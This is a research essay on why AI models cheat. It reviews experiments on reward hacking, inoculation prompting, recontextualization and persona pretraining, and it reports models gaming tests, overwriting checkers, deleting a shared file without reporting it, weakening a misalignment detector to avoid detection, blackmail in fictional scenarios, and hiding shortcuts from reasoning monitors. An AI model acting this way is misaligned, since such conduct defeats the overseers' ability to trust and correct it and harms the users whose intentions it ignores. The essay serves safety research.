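A more direct test would give a model a question it can answer and a reason to answer it wrongly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) includes a similar test among its eight settings. The model receives a multiple-choice question and learns that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. Models cheated most in this setting and two others.

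The experiment counts the wrong answer as gaming whether or not the model knew the right one, so it doesn't measure what the model knew. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity, could help. If a probe found the correct answer inside a model that chose the rewarded wrong one, ignorance would be a much less likely explanation. But the probe couldn't show that the model was using that information. To test that, researchers would have to change the representation and see whether the model's choice changed, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese.

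*Countdown-Code* separates the two outcomes more cleanly by using arithmetic puzzles that a model can either solve or fake by manipulating the test. The researchers can check the arithmetic, so they know when a model has passed without being right. The experiments also suggest that a model may start cheating because it has learned from examples that solutions sometimes involve cheating, which has little to do with what it wants. Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate another model's solutions. Even when only 1% of these examples involved cheating, the models learned to cheat, and the behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. Reinforcement then amplified the cheating and spread it beyond the original kind of puzzle, so imitation explains the start of the cheating better than its growth.

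### How much current models differ

Rates of cheating now vary widely between models. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

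These rates measure only behaviour. In one of Gray Swan's examples, an agent has to free up space in shared file storage. It deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using and finishes without filing a report. The agent might have understood the harm and gone ahead, or it might not have connected the file with the other team, but both cases would count the same towards the rate.

The spread makes it harder to argue that knowing leads reliably to caring. If a better understanding of instructions reduced cheating, more capable models should cheat less, but AISI found no clear trend with capability in its own tests. It attributes the differences between models largely to how developers trained them. The low rates also show that current methods don't inevitably produce frequent cheating, though they don't show whether the models that cheat least care more about the user's intention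 or have learned to avoid things that look like cheating.

### Lapses, permission and outvoted concepts

Some of this behaviour may be forgetfulness. One METR task allowed only a few kinds of operation, and models often used forbidden ones. METR left the task out of its count because it couldn't tell whether the models were exploiting the imperfect scorer or had lost track of the instruction. People also forget errands for family they care about, so forgetting an instruction doesn't show that a model doesn't care about it.

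If lapses explained most cheating, more time to think should reduce it, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a weak effect in the other direction. All six models they compared cheated more on average at high reasoning effort than at low, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. However, the two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning at all, and they cheated less when they reasoned longer in a setting where the model could reach its sales quota only by recording invalid sales. More reasoning seems to restrain some models in some situations. But it also makes a model better at finding loopholes, so the overall result can't rule out lapses.

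Another possibility is that the instructions conflict and the model follows the one it thinks applies. For example, a prompt may ask for working code and also say that the code will be judged by whether it passes the tests. METR raises a similar possibility, that a model sees the task as a game where unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. This is especially plausible in security tests, where the assignment is to break into systems.

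Apparent permission can strongly affect how agents in groups behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on six leading models, with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. An agent could do this while caring about the users if it took acceptance to show what they wanted.

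But permission can't explain all of Vaid's results. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer turned the cheat down. Merely seeing the shortcut seems to have made agents more likely to take it. The effect carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

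The remaining explanation, the one that fits the maze network, is that the concept of the user's intention has some influence but is outweighed. If so, strengthening the concept should reduce cheating. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models cheated substantially less when the prompt told them not to exploit a specific feature of the task, or allowed them to withdraw from a task they couldn't complete honestly, though some still cheated. The user's intention therefore has some weight in these models.

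METR's o3 is harder to interpret, because instructions barely affected it. The model may have given the user's intention almost no weight, or the pull of the score may have been so strong that it hid the effect of the instructions. Suppose a model would normally cheat in 95% of runs, and an instruction adds one unit of pull against cheating in the small learner's formula. The rate would fall only to about 87%, a difference of one or two runs in 20, which METR's test was too small to detect.

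Removing the incentive to score well would be more informative than adding another instruction. Højmark and colleagues came close when they taught copies of an o3 checkpoint that the grader rewarded honesty, after which the model rarely broke its promise. But the model could have kept its promise to get a better score. If keeping the promise didn't affect the score, any remaining tendency to keep it would have to come from something else.

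## Experiments that change the reasoning behind a rewarded answer

According to shard theory, two models can give the same answer, get the same reward and learn different things from it, because different concepts were active when they answered. Experimenters can test this by holding the answers and rewards fixed and changing the reasoning that leads to the answers. If the theory is right, the models should behave differently afterwards.

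### Honest solutions that led to cheating

In August 2025, ariana_azarbal and colleagues found that training a model only on honest solutions made it cheat more. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems along with the tests for each solution, and one test in each problem was wrong. In one problem, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the numbers 10, 20 and 0. A correct program fails that test, so to pass every test the model has to "special-case" its program by making it return the wrong answer for that particular input. The experimenters counted this as hacking.

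The experimenters first generated ten solutions to each problem, using a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) that encouraged hacking. The prompt instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. Another language model, used as a judge, classified 28% of the solutions as hacks. The experimenters kept one honest solution at random for each problem that had one and discarded the rest. They checked many of the chosen solutions by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, all ending in honest code.

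The experimenters then trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate these examples. This amounts to one round of reinforcement that rewards honest solutions and ignores the others. In standard training, they kept the system prompt at the start of each example. In what they called recontextualized training, they deleted it, so that each solution appeared to answer an ordinary request. The reasoning and the code were the same in both.

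The model trained with the prompt hacked less than before, while the model trained without it hacked significantly more, even though the new problems were of exactly the same kind as the old ones. This is probably because the deleted prompt had influenced the reasoning in the examples. In half of them the model mentioned the tests, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one of the tests was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, it noticed the bad test, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote a correct function.

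When Azarbal sampled ten examples at random, the reasoning seemed innocent in seven, borderline in one and suspicious in two. If the percentages apply to all 146 examples, only about 47 stated an intention to pass the tests. Those, perhaps with subtler traces in the rest, were enough to outweigh the honest endings of all 146.

Training other OpenAI models on the same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often hacked before training. In every model, though, recontextualized training led to more hacking than standard training did.

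A simple calculation shows how the same training could have opposite effects. Suppose that a model hacks only after reasoning about how to pass the tests. Let r be the share of attempts in which it reasons this way and c the chance that it then hacks, so that its rate of hacking is

H = r × c.

In the training examples, r is about 32% and c is zero. A model that starts with r at 5% and c at 60% hacks in 3% of attempts. If training moves both numbers halfway to their values in the examples, r becomes 18.5% and c becomes 30%, so hacking rises to 5.6%. A model that starts with r at 90% and c at 60% hacks in 54% of attempts, and the same training lowers this to 18%. These starting values are invented, but several readers of the experiment proposed a similar explanation. They thought the model already expected to give honest answers and had more to learn from the unusual reasoning.

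The calculation also predicts that the rise is temporary. If training moved the first model nine-tenths of the way to the examples, it would hack only 1.8% of the time. One reader likewise expected hacking to fall below its original level if training continued much longer. The experiment shows that training on honest answers can increase cheating for a while, but not whether the cheating would persist through a long training run that kept rewarding honesty.

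### What else could explain it

Turner supervised the work and counts it as evidence for his view of reward. He had suggested beforehand that a model might learn the wrong lesson even from perfectly labelled outcomes, though he admits that his prediction was less precise than the result. He thinks training reinforced both the model's decision to take the right action and its tendency to consider the wrong one.

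Some readers objected that this idea was older than shard theory, since researchers had worried well before 2022 about models that earn their rewards for the wrong reasons, as the CoinRun agents did. A defender of Turner replied that in those cases the wrong goal helps the model earn the reward. Here, thinking about special-casing did not help produce the honest answers, but the model learned to think about it anyway.

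Another reader thought the result followed from how policy-gradient learning works, and credited shard theorists mainly with explaining this to safety researchers. This seems right, since the basic algorithm reinforces unused sentences along with useful ones, and anyone who took that seriously could have predicted the result. The experiment also didn't test whether the model had come to value passing tests or had only acquired a habit of thinking about them.

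Other objections concerned the data. The judge might have let hacks through, but the experimenters first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model picks one of two programs and no judge is needed to identify the hack. Filtering might also have favoured problems that are hard to hack, where a model can talk about hacking but has trouble doing it. Choosing one honest solution out of ten for each problem reduces this bias, because the model will often produce at least one honest solution even to a problem it usually hacks.

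The most serious alternative explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. The honest code might carry some trace of the prompt that encouraged hacking. Subliminal learning works mainly between models that share starting parameters, so the experimenters took the results on other OpenAI models as evidence that it couldn't explain the whole effect. It could still explain part of the effect in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

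The experimenters hadn't run the obvious control, which is to train on the answers without the reasoning. One reader guessed that the rise in hacking would then mostly vanish, and Azarbal agreed that the test would be very informative. Azarbal also predicted that halving the number of examples that mention tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models, which implies that something besides explicit talk of tests contributed to it. In a later comment, Azarbal still considered the suspicious reasoning and the subliminal effect hard to separate, and suggested having a different model rewrite all the reasoning from scratch.

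### Removing every successful cheat

The experimenters thought that deleting a prompt was almost certainly not why leading models cheat. They worried more generally that training that makes a model think more about cheating might make it cheat more, even if developers detect cheating reliably. In related work, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Specification gaming rose by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. Averaged across settings, the increase was 301% in coding and 43% elsewhere. They suggest that the models either gamed similar tasks during training or generalized from harmless reasoning, but their comparison doesn't show which happened.

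*Steering RL Training* comes closer to isolating the second possibility. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with its written reasoning switched off. A loophole in the environment let the model replace the function that checked its solutions with one it had written. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat 0.09% of the time. After 200 steps of ordinary training, it cheated on 79% of the test problems.

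The experimenters then used a perfect detector to exclude every successful cheat from the updates, so training never reinforced cheating. Cheating still rose to 0.9%. The detector had let through correct solutions that also replaced the checking function unnecessarily, and rewarding them made the replacement more common. Some later solutions replaced the function but were wrong, and those counted as cheats.

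Penalizing the cheats, instead of ignoring them, kept the rate at about zero. Based on the policy-gradient formula, this may be because a penalized example weakens whatever was active, including the tendency to tamper with the checker, while an excluded example leaves the weights unchanged. Still, excluding the cheats removed almost all of the 79%, so in this environment what the developers rewarded mattered far more than what came along with it.

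### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If the context of a rewarded act affects what a model learns from it, developers might be able to make bad examples harmless by changing the context. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* by adding an explicit request for the bad behaviour to each training example and removing the request afterwards. In one experiment, they trained the base version of Qwen 2 7B, another small open model, on solutions that all passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. When the training prompts asked for code that would work only on that test, the model learned to hack less and solved more problems correctly than when it was trained without the request. With two of the four requests they tried, it did better than before training, even though the training data contained no honest solutions.

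A second experiment separated two correlated concepts, much as the earlier calculation separated approval from welfare. A model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 using training data in which every review that mentioned ambience scored 3 or 4 and all others scored lower. The researchers then tested it on reviews with the correlation reversed. A normally trained model did badly because it had learned to use ambience as a proxy for a good review. A model whose training prompt told it to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambience regained most of the lost accuracy. Prompts that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, helped much less.

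Wichers and colleagues think the request works by removing pressure on the model to internalize the behaviour. If the model already hacks when told to, it doesn't need to change to match the examples. In the small learner, the update is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the action, and imitation training has the same factor. Suppose a model would hack 5% of the time after an ordinary request and 90% of the time after a request to hack. A hacked example then produces an update proportional to 0.95 after the ordinary request and 0.10 after the request to hack, a 9.5-fold difference. The request to hack doesn't make the rest of the code much easier to predict, so the model still learns to program at nearly the full rate.

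If this explanation is right, the requests that bring out the behaviour most strongly should also protect best against learning it. Across four tests, the correlation between how strongly a request brought out the behaviour and how well it protected against it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The base version of Qwen 2 was an exception. None of the requests made it hack before training, probably because it was poor at following instructions, but they still protected it. A smaller update can't explain this, but credit assignment might. Every hacked example included the request, so the model could have learned to associate hacking with the request instead of with programming in general.

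Inoculation can be brittle. In an experiment on sycophancy, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it were. Longer training sometimes weakened the protection, and in some cases the models became more willing to comply with harmful requests. Developers also need to know in advance which behaviour they want to block.

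Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea in a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to maths questions, written entirely in capitals. Models normally learn both habits from such data. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When they included an instruction to capitalize instead, it learned to answer in Spanish without the capitals.

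One of their experiments shows that the meaning of the instruction matters more than its wording. The researchers first taught a small model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and a character called Bob writes in Spanish. A training prompt that relied on this association could then inoculate the model against the corresponding habit. The same prompt didn't work on a model that hadn't learned the association. This fits shard theory well, because the prompt affected learning only when it activated the relevant concept.

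Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, behaves badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour, though the model still learned to write insecure code. The researchers suggest that, without the instruction, the model treats the bad code as a sign of bad intent and its character shifts to match. The instruction provides another explanation for the code, so training changes the model's character less.

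But inoculation suppresses broad misalignment without erasing it. Some system prompts still brought it out in the inoculated models. One was "You write insecure code", which doesn't ask for anything malicious and hadn't appeared in training. The researchers couldn't explain this.

In the perfect-labels experiment, recontextualized training on honest solutions produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on nothing but hacks. But a reader pointed out that the standard training kept the prompt that encouraged hacking, so the model might have learned only to follow instructions. In effect, the prompt inoculated it. A fairer comparison is with recontextualized training on hacks, which produced the most hacking of all.

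### Permission during reinforcement learning

Both teams trained their models on finished examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own examples, and an instruction to cheat makes it cheat more often while it is learning. Anthropic tried this in a November 2025 study of how learning to cheat can make a model misaligned more broadly. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when programming. One would expect such a split under shard theory, since rewards given in conversation mostly affect the influences active there.

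Anthropic then changed the system prompt during training to say that cheating was allowed. According to Azarbal's summary, the model kept cheating, but the cheating no longer led to wider misalignment. Of all these experiments, this is perhaps the closest to shard theory's central claim. The model was rewarded for the same kind of act with and without permission, but it learned something much worse when the act broke the rules. However, the experiment is less controlled than the perfect-labels one, because permission probably changed how often and in what ways the model cheated, as well as its reasons for cheating.

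In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation gave only modest protection against learning to cheat. In some runs the model ended up cheating little, while in others it learned the cheat almost completely. The prompt that protected best also harmed the model's coding the most.

A related method, recontextualization, reverses the perfect-labels experiment. Azarbal defines it as generating answers with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then reinforcing them as if they were responses to prompts that tolerate it. In effect, this trains the model to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour.

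Suppose a model cheats in 5% of attempts when a prompt discourages cheating, 20% with a neutral prompt and 60% with permission. If every cheat earns the same reward, the expected push towards cheating is proportional to

(rate of cheating when generating) × (1 − rate of cheating under the training prompt).

| Prompt when generating | Prompt when training | Push towards cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 |
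| Permission | Permission | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 |
| Neutral | Permission | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 |
| Discouragement | Permission | 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 |

The second row is inoculation during reinforcement learning. Each cheat teaches the model less, but there are three times as many, so the total push is greater than in ordinary training. Azarbal gives the same reason, without the figures, for doubting that inoculation will reduce cheating during reinforcement learning. Inoculation may still be worthwhile if the model associates cheating with having permission, as Anthropic's result suggests. The last two rows are forms of recontextualization, which avoids the extra cheats.

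These figures cover only the rewarded cheats. They leave out honest attempts, which usually have the opposite effect, and the drawback of training a model on answers it would have been unlikely to give under the new prompt. Azarbal acknowledges that recontextualization sometimes reduces how much the model learns. In one experiment that combined it with a strong monitor, the training reward and the true quality of the work were both lower than with standard training. Recontextualization still allowed more learning than other constraints strong enough to prevent specification gaming.

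Training with prompts that discouraged misbehaviour didn't always work best. When Azarbal tested models with prompts that encouraged misbehaviour, those trained with such prompts misbehaved less than those trained with neutral ones. This makes sense if the former had learned that permission isn't a reason to cheat.

### Supplying the reasons first

Developers can also influence what a model thinks about before they start rewarding it. In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents about Claude (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). One set described a Claude that often cheats to maximize reward, and the other a Claude that never does. Neither set contained examples of cheating. The researchers then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat, and also checked how often they reasoned about getting reward.

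| Model | Documents | Cheating | Reasoning about reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest test model | None | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Largest test model | Claude cheats | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Largest test model | Claude never cheats | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | None | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| Haiku | Claude cheats | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Haiku | Claude never cheats | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The documents about an honest Claude made the models cheat less but think about reward more. Some of these documents argued that following the user's intentions is the best way to earn reward, and the models seem to have adopted this argument. A concept of reward can therefore become more active while behaviour improves, as long as the model believes that honesty earns reward. Such honesty would be fragile because it depends on that belief. The effects also varied across models, and one of the larger ones didn't cheat more after reading about a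 Claude that cheats.

Normal training as an assistant removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests, and greatly weakened the others. In a further experiment, the researchers took models that had already learned to be helpful and showed little interest in reward, then trained them by reinforcement in an environment that rewarded cheating. All of them cheated more, but those that had earlier been trained on documents about a Claude that cheats also reasoned about reward substantially more than the rest. The documents' influence had apparently lasted through training that hid it, and returned when cheating was rewarded.

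In a later Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used the method to try to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional scenarios designed to elicit these actions. The model did one of these things 22% of the time on average. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant refrains, which lowered the rate only to 15%.

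The researchers then generated new responses with an added system prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the prompt before training. They again kept only responses in which the assistant resisted. The assistant now tended to explain its decision in terms of its values, whereas before it had often ignored the opportunity. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set of the same kind lowered it to about 1%. The result held when they cut each dataset to 8,000 examples.

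This procedure is almost the same as the one in the perfect-labels experiment. In both, researchers added a prompt, kept the responses with good outcomes, and trained on them with the prompt removed. GPT-4o-mini learned to cheat from reasoning produced under a prompt about passing tests, while Claude learned to behave well from reasoning produced under a prompt about ethics. These results are good evidence that the reasons shown alongside an action affect what a model learns from it. They don't establish which feature of the reasoning matters, because the ethical prompt may also have made the responses more detailed or changed their tone.

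Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model to give advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own. With 3 million tokens of this advice, the model matched its best result from training on about 85 million tokens of tempting scenarios. Claude wasn't the one tempted in the advice conversations, which makes it harder to explain the improvement as memorized refusals. Most of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

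The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, before the models learned to act as assistants. With enough of this material, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. On a shard-theory account, the documents would have made the intended concepts more available when the models were rewarded, like the head start in the two-concept calculation. But the later rewards also favoured good behaviour, so the experiment didn't test whether the head start would survive rewards for other behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

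The models also showed some sign of not having fully adopted the character they had read about. Their answers differed depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude believes or asked "what do you think". The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Another team, led by Chloe Li, adds a similar stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the team trains the model on invented memos, research reports and case studies that discuss its developers' rules from different angles, and then on examples of the behaviour the rules require. Li's team thinks that a model trained only on examples learns patterns of conduct without the principles behind them, and so fails in new situations.

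In 2023, Byrnes proposed a more direct approach for brain-like AI, the kind he studies: attaching motivation to a concept without waiting for rewarded behaviour. The AI would first learn about the world. Its developers would then find the pattern of activity that stands for "human flourishing", for example by seeing what becomes active when the AI meets the phrase, and adjust its motivational system to treat that pattern as very good. Because this step rewards no action, the AI could not mistakenly credit a reward to a proxy. The developers would still have to find the right pattern, and the AI would still have to apply a loose concept to situations unlike any it had learned from.

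### When the written reasons aren't the real ones

If bad reasoning can teach a model to cheat, developers may want to penalize that reasoning directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, because a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

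Penalizing certain sentences trains the model to stop writing them, which it can often do without changing how it chooses. The experiments on reasoning have the same problem. Some readers of the perfect-labels experiment proposed filtering out every example that mentions tests, which might remove the cause of the cheating or only a visible sign of it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the reasons were explanations addressed to the user, and the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning in the training data. The model might have learned to care about those reasons, or only to give them and act consistently with what it had said.

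The evidence from behaviour is stronger than the evidence from text. Claude Sonnet 4 acted better in scenarios quite unlike the advice it had trained on, so it must have learned more than a way of talking. But a model that had learned to act like a principled assistant, without being moved by the principles, could have done the same. To tell whether the principles move the model, researchers would have to find the concepts in the network that underlie its stated reasons and change them, as Mini and colleagues did with a maze-solving network's representation of the cheese.

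## Whether the gap between knowing and caring returns

Writers have meant three different things by the gap between knowing and caring, and shard theory has a different answer to each.

### Modules, signals and effects

In the classical version of the gap, the machine has its knowledge in one part and its goal in another. According to shard theory, learners aren't built this way, because a juice shard can't exist without a concept of juice.

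The philosopher Sara Aronowitz questions the separation for another reason in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*. She argues that a mind's values lie partly in how it divides up the possibilities and partly in any explicit scores it gives them. Suppose an assistant sorts its possible replies only by whether the user will like them. Helpful and harmful replies that please the user then fall into the same group, and no score for the group can favour the helpful ones. However, such an assistant would lack the relevant knowledge, so it wouldn't be a case of knowing without caring.

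A second version of the gap concerns training. Shard theory assumes that prediction corrects what a learner knows while reward shapes what it values, and the theory does not guarantee that the learner's knowledge and values will agree.

The gap between knowing and caring matters most to people who rely on an AI when the finished system represents human values accurately but something else determines its choices. Shard theory allows this outcome but doesn't require it. If this happens, users don't benefit from the system's knowledge and motives sharing the same parameters.

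### Why it might return

The argument that the gap returns does not assume that the model has a separate goal module. A language model learns from text what is good for people, but reward strengthens whichever concepts were active, whether or not they were accurate. Long training then favours the concept that fits the rewards best. The model can therefore understand welfare very well and still make decisions that depend mostly on approval.

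Language models acquire their understanding before most of their rewards, which seems to remove the classical argument's timing problem. But the criteria for those rewards still come from outside that understanding, so developers' mistakes now enter through the rewards instead of the code. Raters can reward only what they notice, and test suites cover only what somebody thought to test. Even if a model understands welfare better than its raters do, as it may, training will still adjust it to fit their ratings.

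The gap returns in a weaker form, though. The classical machine gives human values no weight by design, whereas a learned system might give them much or little weight, depending on its rewards, the order of its training and what it was representing when rewards arrived. o3 admitted to METR that its shortcut went against the user's intention, which shows that a model can know what the user wants and still not act on it, but the size of this failure varied enormously between tasks.

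### How much a little concern is worth

If caring comes in degrees, a model that mostly wants approval may still care somewhat about welfare. Whether this helps depends on the plans available to it. Suppose a planner chooses among N plans that vary in how much approval they bring, A, and how much good they do, W. Both follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average plan, and ρ is the correlation between them. The planner picks the plan with the highest value of A + kW, where k is the weight of welfare relative to approval. On average, the chosen plan's welfare is

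(k + ρ) / √(1 + k² + 2kρ) × m(N),

where m(N) is the average of the highest of N draws from the bell curve. It is about 1.16 for 5 plans and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Do pleasing plans tend to help? | Weight on welfare, k | Welfare of the best of 5 plans | Welfare of the best of 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (ρ = 0.6) | 0 | +0.70 | +1.94 |
| Yes (ρ = 0.6) | 0.2 | +0.82 | +2.29 |
| No (ρ = −0.3) | 0 | −0.35 | −0.97 |
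| No (ρ = −0.3) | 0.2 | −0.12 | −0.34 |
| No (ρ = −0.3) | 0.5 | +0.24 | +0.67 |

When plans that please people generally help them, even a planner with no concern for welfare does a lot of good, and it does more as it considers more plans. When approval and welfare are negatively correlated, considering more plans helps only if k + ρ is positive. A weight of 0.5 is enough to meet this condition, while a weight of 0.2 only reduces the harm. Partial concern therefore narrows the gap, but below a certain weight a more capable planner still does more harm. Real plans won't follow bell curves exactly, and the correlation may change among the most extreme plans, where the calculation is least reliable.

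Shard theorists also expect many values to form at once, so some concern for people could survive among the proxies, though it might be weak and limited to certain situations. By the end of the story in Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, the AI values power and games as well as diamonds. It also weakly values human approval, but that value is active mainly near people in settings like those of its early training.

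These values then go through what Turner calls a values handshake, an agreement among shards on a more coherent policy. Without one, an AI drawn to nearby diamonds might stop to look at them and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. A more coherent policy would serve all its shards better, so the AI modifies itself to adopt one. Only the shards active at the time influence the agreement. By then, the AI has already killed everyone, despite weakly valuing approval. Turner wasn't trying to protect people in this story, so it doesn't predict how an assistant would behave. But it illustrates that a value can survive training and still be too weak to change what the AI does, or inactive when it matters. Having many values makes complete indifference to people less likely, but it doesn't ensure that concern for them has much influence on the AI's actions.

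### Caring about a friend

Human friendship is better evidence that learning can close the gap. In CHAI's example, a friend's smile is the reward, yet most people come to care about the friend as well as the smile. They wouldn't want a drug that kept the friend smiling through years of misery.

In a related example, Turner imagines looking for the plan that would make his future self most convinced that he was spending time with his friends. He predicts that this plan would leave him daydreaming with no friends there, so his wish to be with them counts against it. He also points out that some people come to value diamonds without an exact definition of a diamond or an especially precise reward system.

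The theory can explain this by the variety of rewards in a friendship. Over several years, they come from jokes, meals, help with moving house and comfort after a bad day. The friend is common to all these occasions, so influences tied to the friend are reinforced more than influences tied to any one of them, just as the diamond shard is in Turner's story.

This is less reassuring for an AI assistant, which meets a different user in each conversation but may have the same grading model throughout. "Help whoever is asking" also fits most of its rewards, so the comparison doesn't settle what the assistant will value. If Byrnes is right about social instincts, people may also have an innate tendency that helps them come to care about their friends. Friendship shows that learners can come to care about something beyond their rewards, although many people want their friends' approval more than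 is good for those friends. It doesn't show how often an artificial learner would come to care in this way.

### Characters learned from text

A language model may not need reward to connect its concepts to action. To predict what a kind nurse will do next, a model has to represent what would be good for the patient and then produce an action based on that. If later training turns the model into a character like the nurse, it acquires the concept and the habit of acting on it together.

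Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, proposing that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had included no examples of this.

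Here a belief changed behaviour without any reward, although according to the classical argument a belief can't do this alone. But the belief was about the character the model was playing. A belief about what is good for the user will affect a model's behaviour only if the model represents the Assistant as someone who acts on such beliefs. Human writing is full of swindlers who understand people well and use this against them, so pretraining teaches a model to simulate characters who understand people without caring about them, as well as characters who care.

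Changing a model's pretraining text can change how often it chooses misaligned actions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on choices between a safe action and a tempting but misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. A second model chose it 9% of the time after pretraining on text that included about 1% invented documents about AIs behaving well in similar situations. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models had the same further training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 34% and 9%.

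These multiple-choice questions measured how the model predicted an AI assistant would behave. That prediction is close to a motive if the model acts by predicting its own character, but it is only more knowledge if something else can override the character.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to give the model a specific character from the beginning. They added short first-person reflections to about 10% of the pretraining documents, in which the future assistant commented on the text in light of a written constitution. Among their larger models, which had 3 billion parameters, those trained on the reflections throughout pretraining chose the misaligned option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Models that received the same reflections only near the end of pretraining showed no such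 improvement.

The grammatical person of the reflections mattered too. In tests on a smaller model, training on third-person reflections was little better than ordinary pretraining at getting the model to follow the constitution. This suggests that, at least at that size, describing good values is less effective than showing the assistant speaking from them. Tice and colleagues, however, succeeded with documents about AIs in general, and found that adding them in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The two teams used different texts and tests, so the disagreement about timing remains open.

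The gap returned in Minder and colleagues' experiment. The benefit on moral dilemmas appeared only when the later training used answers written in the same character. When that training used ordinary answers to the same questions, the model didn't apply the character's values to the dilemmas, even though it had learned the character in pretraining. The researchers call the missing step persona binding, in which training connects the assistant to the character the model already knows.

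Once connected, the values were fairly durable. When the researchers removed the direction in the network's activity that produces refusals, the models lost their resistance to harmful requests, but those with early reflections still followed the constitution better than the others. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened all the models' values, but the models with early reflections still did better than the rest. Minder and colleagues haven't tested whether the connection survives reinforcement learning, which shard theory predicts would strengthen proxies.

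A character can also be the wrong one without anyone being able to tell. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that a model could take the Assistant to be sincerely good or to be a deceiver biding its time, and that both would behave identically in training. If each training example counts as evidence about the character, then

odds after training = odds before training × P(behaviour | sincere) / P(behaviour | deceptive).

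If the two characters would give every answer with the same probability, the last ratio is 1, so odds of 19 to 1 in favour of sincerity would still be 19 to 1 after a million examples. Better pretraining text can raise the initial odds, but training on ordinary good behaviour can't raise them further.

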